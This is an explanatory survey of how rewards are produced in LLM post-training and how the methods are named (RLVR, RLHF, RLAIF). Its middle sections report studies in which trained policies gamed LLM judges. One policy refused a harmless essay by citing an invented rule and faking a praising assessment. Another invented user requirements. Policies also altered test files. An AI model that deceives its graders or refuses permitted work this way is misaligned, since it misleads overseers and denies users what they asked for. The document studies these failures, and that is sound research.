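*Rubric Curriculum RL* uses a 4B model to interpret 13 criteria that the researchers chose. Under these criteria, stories should have sensory detail, subtle themes and some unresolved mystery, and should avoid "moralizing conclusions". These are familiar standards from creative writing classes. One of Aesop's fables would lose most of its comparisons because it states its moral in the last line and describes almost nothing. The three annotators preferred the resulting stories, but they also rated them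 on criteria of this kind.

RL-XAR has the clearest outside standard, since the expert passages existed before any judge read them. For paper sections, that standard reflects the taste of published computer scientists, as far as a model can express that taste in a rubric. An outsider who doubts the grader can at least check how it scores an expert's original. Ordinary chat seldom has such an original, although researchers at Meta and Yale have used a pairwise judge there too.

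## General chat scored by a model with no reference answer

Most requests to a chatbot come without an expert's answer, a rubric or a published original. If someone asks for advice about a difficult flatmate, a judge model has only the request, the response and some general instructions about what makes a response good. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on such judges' scores to find out whether a judge that reasons before scoring provides a better reward than one that scores immediately.

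Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this, because they had found that reasoning judges did better on fixed sets of labelled responses. But they had not systematically tested what happens when a policy trains on those judges' scores.

### One judge as the standard for the others

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers treated its scores as the truth. They chose it partly because it shows its reasoning, which smaller models can learn to imitate.

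The gold judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9 to responses from the *Tülu 3* preference data, which covers a wide range of instructions. The researchers used about 164,000 scored examples to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores. These smaller models were the training judges. Some learned to output a score straight away. Others learned to write out the gold judge's reasoning before the score, then went through a round of reinforcement learning that mostly fixed formatting faults such as endless repetition.

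Each training judge then supplied the rewards for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers trained the policies with GRPO on about 117,000 instructions that they had not used to train the judges, with eight rollouts per prompt and up to 1,200 steps. Training with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran only the judge.

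Whole-number scores would often leave several rollouts level, so the reward uses the probabilities that the training judge gives to all ten scores:

reward = Σ score × P(score)

If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.2, the reward is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 7.1.

Throughout training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The training judge had learned its standard from the gold judge, so the two were meant to score responses alike. A widening gap between their scores therefore means that the policy has learned to produce responses on which the training judge imitates the gold judge poorly.

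### Two kinds of judge, two results

When the training judge didn't reason, its scores and the gold judge's scores diverged every time. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell, whichever policy the researchers started from.

Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also nearly reached the maximum training reward, but their gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These curves alone would suggest that reasoning had solved the problem.

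GRPO's division by the standard deviation may help explain such a sudden change, because it gives a single rollout that uses a new trick a large advantage even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others'. A policy may take a long time to find a trick, but the trick can then spread quickly.

### Refusals that the judges praised

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a policy trained with a reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the user's request, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it. It then wrote text that made the response appear to have ended, followed by what looked like an outside assessment praising the refusal. Finally, it made up a rule that banned that specific request.

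One request was for an essay of at least 350 words about habits a person should change to become successful. The request was harmless, and no rule prohibited it, but the gold judge's reasoning treated the invented rule as real. It concluded that the essay was disallowed, so refusing was correct and the response deserved a 9.

The judge's prompt already included safeguards against this kind of manipulation. After seeing similar tricks in preliminary runs, the researchers had added markers around the response and told the judge to treat everything between them as part of it, and to give a very low score to any response that seemed designed to win a high one. When the refusals appeared anyway, the researchers reworded and restructured the prompt and added rules against this trick, but the gold judge still gave such refusals high scores.

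A reference essay might have helped, since a refusal doesn't resemble an essay, but judges have also accepted empty answers to mathematics problems even when given the correct solution. In general chat, though, the judge must also decide what the user is entitled to, and developers train models to regard some refusals as correct. The policy exploited this by supplying false evidence that its refusal was correct.

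### High scores on a public benchmark

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. The test used Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard prompts, such as open-ended software and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a baseline model, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts.

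The table shows results for two Llama-3.1-8B policies, one trained with a 4B judge that scores single responses and one with an 8B judge that compares pairs. The benchmark adjusts the percentages in the table for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
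| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The pointwise policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, which would put it behind only o3 when ranked against the 28 other models listed. A Llama model of the same generation with almost nine times as many parameters scored 36.4%. Someone who saw only the ranking might conclude that the researchers had found an extraordinarily good way to teach a small model to write.

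The trick worked less well on the hard prompts, where the pointwise policy scored 39.1%. It also depended on the starting model. The Qwen policies did not score as high on this benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the models.

### Comparing responses in pairs

In the pairwise runs, a rollout's reward was the share of the other seven rollouts that it beat. The two kinds of judge still led to different results when they compared responses instead of scoring them. On a fixed test set, the judge without reasoning picked the gold judge's preferred response 90.0% of the time, but the policy trained with it again exploited its errors. The reasoning judge did so 94.8% of the time, and the policy trained with it got high scores from the gold judge, which compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

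Those scores also came from manipulation, but by a different method. The policy answered the request but added detailed requirements that the user had never stated and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and to mark the competing response down for ignoring them. The policy also wrote repeatedly that the text had ended and that its response was of high quality.

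This works on many kinds of request, which may be why the pairwise policy also did well on hard prompts. Without the adjustment for style, it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. The researchers therefore tried only one policy and one size of judge.

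### Larger judges, rubrics and penalties

Several ordinary remedies failed to protect the judges that gave a score immediately:

- **Size.** Larger judges delayed the exploitation and generally led to a higher peak in the gold score. But policies exploited all four sizes, including the 14B judge, by the end of training.
- **Rubrics.** The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B judge used it both in its own training and when scoring the policy. This made the judge agree more with the gold judge, but the policies still exploited it. A list of what a response should contain can be incomplete, as the medical rubrics were, and a judge can also misapply it.
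- **A penalty for drifting.** The researchers tried four values of β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, from 0.001 to 0.1. The gold score followed the same pattern at every value.

The penalty's failure is not very surprising, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, whether or not its responses improved. A small β leaves room for tricks that raise the score without improving the responses, and a large β also limits real improvement.

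Reasoning alone didn't solve the problem either. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold score peaked higher than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but it declined afterward in both cases. When the original Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge without being trained on the gold judge's scores, the rewards it gave rose quickly while the gold scores improved only slightly.

### Why agreement with the gold judge predicts so little

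Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the gold judge's on 738 responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which for numerical scores is

alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response) / (average squared difference between scores picked at random)

Suppose the average squared difference between the judges' scores is 1, and between scores picked at random it is 8. Alpha is then 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The next table multiplies alpha by 100, so this would appear as 87.5, and a perfect copy of the gold judge would get 100.

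The table shows agreement alongside what happened to the policies. All its 4B and 8B judges reason. Some learned to by imitating the gold judge's reasoning, and others learned only from rewards for accurate scores.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
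| 8B, imitated long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.9 | Showed more severe exploitation than with medium reasoning |
| 4B, no imitation | 85.1 | Showed exploitation, as with no reasoning |
| 8B, no imitation | 86.0 | Showed exploitation, as with no reasoning |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B reasoning judge did, 87.8 against 85.9, but the policies trained with it ended with much lower gold scores. Three of the judges had almost identical agreement, between 85.9 and 86.0, but the policies trained with them turned out differently. A developer choosing a judge by agreement alone would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics.

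The main reason is that the test responses were ordinary attempts by other language models to follow instructions, while training drives the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, however rare it was at the start. If no test response contains an invented rule, alpha doesn't measure how the judge would score one that does.

Including a few such responses in the test set might not reveal the danger either. Suppose it contained one, and a judge gave it a 9 when the gold score was 0. With the invented figures above, this error would add 81/738, or 0.11, to the average squared difference and reduce agreement from 87.5 to about 86.1. That drop is smaller than the gap between the 14B and 4B judges, but the error could determine what the policy learns.

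There is similar evidence from other tasks. In the experiments with planted empty answers, Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict whether a policy would exploit it. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions using retrieved documents. Part of the reward came from a checker, a model that decides whether the evidence supports each claim.

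Ji and colleagues compared four checkers and found that a checker's usefulness for training depended on the distribution of its verdicts on the policy's own output. Accuracy on held-out examples didn't determine whether a checker was useful. This makes sense with GRPO, because a checker that gives nearly every response the same verdict leaves the policy with almost nothing to learn from, even if most of those verdicts are right. This failure differs from the one in general chat, but a fixed test set can miss both.

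### What the small judge learned from the gold judge

Both kinds of reasoning judge wrote out their reasoning, but only those that had imitated the gold judge led to policies with high gold scores. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that imitated the gold judge's short reasoning used about 43 tokens on average, compared with 200 for medium and 982 for long.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that this reasoning teaches a judge more than final scores can. But the refusals point to a less encouraging explanation. A judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its errors. A policy trained against this judge is then effectively training against a small copy of the gold judge, and whatever wins undeserved high scores from the copy will probably win them from the original too.

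The judges that had not imitated the gold judge presumably had weaknesses it didn't share. Tricks that worked on them didn't work on the gold judge, so its scores fell, which warned the researchers. The better copies gave no such warning. If this explanation is right, reasoning judges look better partly because the gold judge's scores no longer revealed the exploitation.

No training judge had imitated GPT-4.1, so its verdicts show that the weakness is not limited to gpt-oss-120b and its copies. However, OpenAI developed both models, so they may have learned similar habits about refusals. Comparing their verdicts with those of another company's judge and a group of human readers would help show whether the weakness is common to many judges or specific to OpenAI's models.

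We can't determine from the gold scores which kind of training judge led to more useful responses, because the high-scoring policy didn't write the essay a user asked for.

### More judges and stricter judges

Liu and colleagues recommend updating the judge as the policy learns to exploit its weaknesses, for example by training the judge on manipulative responses or by combining several judges and prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues combined models from three companies in their panel for medical answers, so a trick had to fool several judges with different training.

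Combining several judges works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined judges that scored answers to factual questions without a reference answer. When one judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, depending on the judge, the model and the questions, compared with 16% to 36% when that judge accepted the correct answer. A majority vote would therefore have repeated most of these errors. The figures cover only correct answers, so they don't show how often several judges would accept the same invented rule.

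In the same study, a stricter judge reduced the share of wrong answers from 31% to 2% in a Qwen model and from 18% to 0.4% in a Llama model, but the models also refused more questions, including ones they would have answered correctly. That may be acceptable for factual questions, where a wrong answer can be worse than none. For a request such as the essay on habits, refusing is nearly always a failure, so a strict judge would have to penalise unnecessary refusals as well as bad writing.

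### How far the findings extend

The gold judge is a model that Liu and colleagues use in place of human preferences. On ordinary answers, it seems a reasonable substitute for another strong judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared it with GPT-4o as a grader of short factual answers. The gold judge was more lenient on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but both graders' scores showed the same large drops in accuracy for two training methods. On another set of questions, the two graders' results were nearly the same.

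The scale of the experiment also limits what we can conclude. The policies had between 4 and 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, and the largest training judge had 14 billion. A stronger policy might find subtler tricks, but its developers would probably use a stronger judge too, and we can't tell from this study which would have the greater effect. The refusals fooled two judges, both from 2025. Newer models may be harder to fool, although in the audits with empty answers this varied greatly between models.

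The policies may have found this trick more easily because they started as chat models. Developers had already trained them to refuse some requests, so they could probably write refusals from the first step. That would fit the idea of exposure, that a policy exploits a weakness only if it sometimes writes the kind of text that triggers it. A policy that had never learned to refuse might have found another trick, or needed much longer to find this one.

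The judges had no reference answer, but a person can see without one that these rewards were wrong. The request was for an essay, the response contained none, and the rule against writing one was made up. A developer could also have caught this policy by having a program count refusals during training and looking for a sharp increase on harmless requests. That count would have missed the pairwise policy, which answered every request but made up requirements that competing responses would fail.

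## Which of these methods are RLVR, RLHF or RLAIF

The Meta and Yale researchers who ran these chat experiments classify training on an LLM judge's scores as RLHF or RLAIF. Su and colleagues, who trained on a model's verdicts about exam answers, call their method RLVR because the model compared each response with an expert's answer. Other researchers use that name only when a program computes the rewards. When a paper about essays or medical advice reports using "RLVR", a reader can't tell from the name what produced the rewards.

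### The cases compared

We can describe a reward more precisely by asking where its standard comes from, what applies that standard to each rollout, whether an outsider can show that a reward is wrong, and how many good answers can score well.

| Case | Source of the standard | What applies it | Can an outsider show a reward wrong? | Good answers it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | Mathematics | Program | Yes, by working out the answer | One value, in the notations the program can read |
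| Exam answers (Su and colleagues) | Expert's answer | Model with a reference | Usually, by pointing to the reference | Paraphrases of one answer |
| Probability of the reference (VeriFree, RLPR) | Expert's answer | The policy's own probabilities | Hardly, since the probability is accurate even when it misjudges the reasoning | Mainly one wording |
| Keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | Reference texts by a model | Program | Only if the program miscounts | Texts that share the references' keywords |
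| Choice between two responses (Zhang and colleagues) | Stored preferences, probably both human and machine | Program | Only if the program misreads the label | One of two letters |
| Medical checklists (Gunjal and colleagues) | Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | Model with a rubric | For a single criterion, often | Replies that cover the listed points |
| Paper sections (RL-XAR) | Experts' passages, by way of learned rubrics | Model with a rubric | Sometimes, if the grader marks down an expert's original | Texts that fit the learned rubric |
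| Stories (Jia, Motwani and their colleagues) | Preference labels, or a model's reading of chosen criteria | Model comparing rollouts | Rarely | Any story the judge likes |
| General chat (the Meta and Yale study) | Another model's scores | Model without a reference | Only for plain mistakes, such as believing an invented rule | Any response the judge likes |

Rewards computed by a program aren't always easier to refute than those given by a language model. RLVRR uses a program, but its rewards are harder to refute than the language model's rewards in the exam case. In arithmetic, a program checks an answer that anyone can derive, so the researchers who named RLVR had little reason to ask whether the program or the derivable answer made their rewards verifiable.

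One method can qualify for two of these names, because RLHF and RLAIF refer to whether the standard comes from humans or an AI, while RLVR originally referred to what checks responses against it.

### Only a program counts

The strictest usage of "RLVR" appears mostly in surveys and textbooks. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, requires a "deterministic programmatic verifier", such as a compiler or a unit test, and excludes creative writing. Similarly, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says that preference tuning uses a learned judge to teach a model taste, while RLVR uses a program to teach it judgement.

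In their survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun make a good case for distinguishing RLHF from RLVR because the hard part of the work differs. In RLHF, developers have to estimate an unknown reward from people's noisy choices. In RLVR, they can compute the reward, but responses that earn it may be rare. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer and provide no signal. A reward model would give eight letters of condolence different scores from the start, but the developer would have to decide whether to trust those scores.

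However, the definitions are less strict than they look. Krishnamurthy contrasts the deterministic verifier with a "stochastic reward model", but an ordinary reward model, although it learned from noisy human choices, also gives the same letter the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences.

*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines RLVR by "deterministic, programmatically checkable" rewards, but one of its examples gives a reward of 1 to an image whose CLIP similarity exceeds a threshold. CLIP is a neural network trained on captioned images to measure how well a picture matches a text. The program only checks whether the score passes the threshold, and the score itself comes from a learned model. A developer could turn any reward model into a "verifier" of essays in the same way, by giving a reward of 1 to every essay that scores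 above 7.

A stricter rule would bar trained models from computing any part of the reward. This would exclude CLIP but still allow some poor measures of correctness. Verma's examples of a program include an F1 score, which in question answering usually measures how many words a response shares with the stored answer. Like the word overlap in the wheat question, F1 can rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

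### Automatic checks and reference answers

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on how researchers report RLVR results, defines RLVR more loosely, as training on "automatically checkable" signals instead of models of human preference. Its examples include unit tests, exact matches and checking citations against retrieved documents. Deciding whether a document supports a claim often requires a language model, like the medical checkers that Ji and colleagues compared.

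An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't depend on how developers build the check. If they replace a string comparison with a small model that treats 0.5π and 90° as the same angle, the task and the correct answer stay the same. It would be odd to rename the method because its checker improved.

Taken literally, "automatically checkable" could cover every case in the table, because an LLM judge that scores stories is also automatic. Tu and colleagues evidently mean something narrower, since they prefer programs wherever programs exist and ask for extra tests wherever a judge replaces one.

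An NVIDIA guide for developers uses the word "verifier" broadly, for code that scores outputs with tests, simulators, reward models, LLM judges or "human preference labels". The same guide recommends RLVR only where a developer can check correctness algorithmically. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on 37 datasets with 21 of these verifiers, but it is unclear from that count how many of them are programs.

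Su and colleagues extend the term RLVR by using a model instead of a program to compare responses with an expert's answer. They can argue that the verifier only has to recognise that answer in other words. Jiang and colleagues extend the term differently with RLVRR, which still uses a program but checks responses against references written by GPT-4o-mini instead of an expert. They can argue that no model's opinion of a rollout affects its reward, so anyone with the stored checks can reproduce the reward exactly.

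Damani and colleagues use "verifiable" more broadly than either, so broadly that the word excludes few rewards. For stories, the part of their reward that they call verifiable is an LLM judge's choice between the policy's story and one written by a person. A good story may differ from the human one in every respect.

### When only a preference stands behind the score

The Meta and Yale researchers' usage makes sense because a score given without a reference answer, such as a judge's 7 for a letter, depends on somebody's preferences, and the method's name should show whose. Readers who see "RLHF" then know to ask who the annotators were, and those who see "RLAIF" know to ask which model did the judging and what it tends to overrate.

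Judges rarely fit just one of these categories. For example, a company's preference labels and Claude's critiques both shaped the judge for *Writing-Zero*, so neither RLHF nor RLAIF describes it fully.

No usage of "RLVR" is correct by definition, but assuming the strict meaning is riskier for readers. They will trust the rewards too much if these turn out to come from an LLM judge, whereas readers who assume the broad meaning will only be surprised to find a program. It therefore seems best to use "RLVR" alone only for rewards that a program computes without a trained model, and to write "RLVR with a model-based verifier" when a model compares responses with a reference answer, though some methods will still be hard to place.

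### A matter of taste that a program marks

Zhang and colleagues showed their policy two stored responses, and a program checked whether it chose the preferred one. The program uses no trained model, so the method is RLVR on the strict definition. If methods are instead classified by who set the standard, it is RLHF, RLAIF or a mixture, depending on whether people, AI models or both supplied the preferences recorded in the labels.

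If someone swapped the labels of the two herb-tea recipes, the program would reward the new choice just as reliably, and nothing in the recipes would prove the new label wrong. Some labels can be proved right or wrong, for instance when one of the two responses contains a false statement, but the program rewards matching them in the same way as matching labels that are matters of taste.

An ordinary reward model learns from the same kind of data: a prompt, two responses and a label. A program could also count how often the reward model picks the labelled response, but that wouldn't make RLHF a method with verifiable rewards. Zhang and colleagues instead train the policy itself to pick. "RLVR" is an accurate name for this training because a program can check the picks, but the reward only measures how well the policy predicts the labels. It doesn't assess anything the policy writes for a user.

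Turning open questions into multiple-choice questions also lets the policy earn rewards by guessing. To prevent this, ByteDance rewrote multiple-choice science questions as short-answer questions for its reasoning model *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025).

### A judge trained on a checkable task

Some judges in the Meta and Yale study learned only from rewards for accurately predicting the gold judge's scores. A program can compute this reward by comparing two numbers, so the training of these judges fits the strict definition of RLVR. A judge trained this way then scored a policy's responses to open-ended requests, and the policy trained on those responses.

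The second stage is RLAIF. In the first stage, the program verified that the judge could predict another model's score of 7, but not that the response deserved a 7. It also did this only for stored responses. The policy's new responses have no stored scores for comparison, so the policy's reward depends entirely on the judge's score.

The gold judge gave a 9 to a refusal based on a made-up rule, and the program would have given a training judge full marks for predicting that score.

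The judge's reasoning may also be worse than its verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) divides the work of a judge that writes a critique before its verdict into two factors:

P(critique and verdict) = P(critique) × P(verdict, given the critique)

Existing methods supervise only the verdict, and the paper calls it a misconception that this leads to good reasoning. Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two responses. It writes a sound critique 60% of the time and then always picks correctly, and it guesses the rest of the time. It is right 80% of the time, but a quarter of its rewarded verdicts follow an unsound critique. If it has to match a score from 0 to 9 instead, and a guess is right one time in ten, that share falls to about 6%.

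The same kind of training can produce a judge whose verdicts are checkable. The first verifier for *Seed1.5-Thinking* was a language model that compared a response with a reference answer and output "YES" or "NO". It was unreliable on some pairs, such as 2^19 and 524288, which are equal. ByteDance therefore trained a second verifier to reason before giving its verdict, and treated verification as another verifiable task alongside mathematics. On 456 hand-labelled examples, the second verifier was right 99.3% of the time and the first 82.7%. ByteDance chose these examples from cases the first verifier handled inconsistently, so the gap is probably much smaller on ordinary answers.

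Both teams trained a judge on a checkable task, but the judges decide different things. The verifier decides whether two expressions are equal, and anyone can check its answer. A score of 9 from the gold judge rests only on that judge's opinion. Whether the policy's reward is verifiable depends on what the judge decides, regardless of how it was trained.

### An expert's answer applied by a model

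Liu, Shi and Sun classify a study as RLAIF in which GPT-4o rewarded medical answers based on whether they were right or wrong, which sounds much like Su and colleagues' method. They describe the study only briefly and don't say whether GPT-4o saw a reference answer. As Su and colleagues use the terms, the name would depend on whether it did.

One way to settle such a case is to consider how many verdicts would change if another competent judge replaced the first. The more that would change, the more the reward depends on the judge's own standard rather than on the reference answer. On short exam answers, the 72B judge usually agreed with human graders, so the expert's answer evidently determined most verdicts. For essays, two judges could use the same model essay as a reference and still disagree about almost every response, so the reward would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

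This test can miss mistakes that judges share, such as accepting empty answers. The term "RLVR with a model-based verifier" suits the exam case because it refers to both the expert's answer and the verifier, which can make mistakes.

A reference can also be a standard for responses to beat. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference, but lists this under "non-verifiable" rewards. A response succeeds if it is better than the reference, and it can be quite different from it, whereas an exam answer has to mean the same thing as the reference.

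### Several rewards in one training run

Large developers mostly avoid having to choose between the methods, because they use several at once. ByteDance trained *Seed1.5-Thinking* on a mixture of tasks with different rewards:

| Task | What supplies the reward | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Unit tests and a checking script | RLVR |
| 22 kinds of logic puzzle | A program for each kind | RLVR |
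| Mathematics and science | Model with a reference answer | RLVR with a model-based verifier |
| Creative writing, translation, role-play and knowledge questions | Model trained on human preferences, which compares two responses | RLHF |
| A further class of prompts | A verifier and a reward model together | A mixture |

ByteDance calls the whole procedure "long-CoT RLHF", where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. This name leaves out the unit tests that supplied some of the rewards, but a reader who knows the model only for its mathematics might wrongly assume that programs or answer keys supplied all of them.

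Rewards on different scales are hard to combine. A verifier scores a mathematics answer 0 or 1, while a conventional reward model might score one story 6 and another −4. Unless the training algorithm rescales these rewards, the stories will affect the policy far more than the mathematics. ByteDance's writing judge outputs the probability that one response is better than the other, so its scores also lie between 0 and 1. ByteDance found that this made mixed training more stable, and suggests that the judge produces fewer extreme scores.

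Reports from 2026 describe similar mixtures. For *Step 3.5 Flash*, programs check logic, code and whether responses follow instructions. A model-based verifier grades science and mathematics, and in a test of 450 training steps it worked 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based checker. A judge trained on preference pairs scores open-ended tasks and subtracts a penalty for length. For research reports, another judge marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

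*GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes a single "hybrid reward system" for writing, role-play, translation and question answering, which combines rules with two kinds of trained reward model. The developers also used responses by skilled human writers, because they had noticed that training only on a model's output leads to verbose and formulaic prose. They count both subjective and objective questions among these tasks, so the same system covers questions that have a right answer and questions that don't.

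A single reward can combine an LLM judge's score with a program's. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a software agent will observe after it acts. The judge marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and five times the average mark gives a score of up to 25. For some predictions, a program also returns 0 or 25. The paper combines the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1, and describes the program as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking.

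If the ratio gives the weights in a sum, the rule-based verifier has little influence on the reward. A prediction with an average mark of 4 that fails the program gets 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, while one with an average of 3.4 that passes gets 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 25 = 17.8. A prediction with a proven error can therefore score higher than one that passes, which readers wouldn't expect if they knew only that the reward "includes a rule-based verifier".

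Rubrics allow the same thing on a smaller scale. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a sum over criteria, each with its own weight and score, and the formula allows a different scorer for each one. For the letter of condolence, a program could award 2 points for staying under 150 words, and a judge could award 3 for naming the father and 5 for being consoling. An outsider could check the word count and the name, but the 5 points for being consoling, half of the reward, would still be a matter of opinion.

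### What a name predicts about failures

When a method is RLVR in the strict sense, anyone with the program and the stored answers can recompute a reward, but the policy may still hack the reward. Krishnamurthy considers RLVR particularly effective against reward hacking because it ties the reward to verifiable truth. However, a program may check something other than truth, and policies have exploited programs by piling up keywords and by altering a test file.

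The broad sense of RLVR gives one name to rewards that fail in opposite ways. Su and colleagues' verifier may accept worthless responses, while RLVRR may mark down excellent and unusual ones, so a developer should test each with the kind of response it may misjudge.

The questions in the table are more informative than the labels. If a model applies the standard, text addressed to that model may raise the reward, as the invented assessments did in general chat. If a program applies it, such text has no effect, but the policy can exploit anything the program fails to check. If the reward gives credit for only a few of the good answers, training will probably make the policy's writing more uniform, even when every score is accurate.

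The source of the standard matters even when the scoring is perfect. The survey of rubric-guided training treats a rubric as one of many possible estimates of what matters for a prompt, and describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle estimate. This description fits the medical model whose advice met more of its checklist while becoming longer and less accurate.

### What a paper has to report

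To classify a reward, a reader needs to know who or what wrote the standard, who labelled the data behind any trained judge, and exactly what the scorer sees. "Human-annotated" isn't a sufficient description if part of a preference collection came from models, as in Zhang and colleagues' data. A judge may produce the same kind of verdict with or without the reference answer, and one that reads only the last line will reward different habits from one that reads the whole response.

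For a training run that mixes rewards, a paper should give the share of prompts scored with each reward and the weights within any combined score. Benchmark results can't replace this information. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 350 of 527 comparisons of reports written in Chinese. That result doesn't show whether the training reward came from human preferences, a checklist or an LLM judge's subjective rating.

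When an LLM judge evaluates the results, Tu and colleagues ask for a stress test in which the judge scores the same outputs under several versions of its instructions and researchers report the spread. Suppose a judge gives a trained policy 62 points and the starting model 58, but rewording the instructions moves either score by up to 5. The 4-point gain might then be due to the wording. Reporting this test, the judge's exact instructions and its model version would also be useful when the judge supplies rewards.

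Papers should also report how often the scorer wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses, since the two errors have different effects in training. NVIDIA advises developers to run a reward function on 50 to 100 outputs before training and compare the scores with their own judgement. This takes little effort and will catch common faults. But a fault that affects 2% of outputs has a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50, and an exploit that the policy learns later won't appear at all. The most important error rates are therefore those on responses from the end of training, marked by people or by a judge that wasn't used in training.
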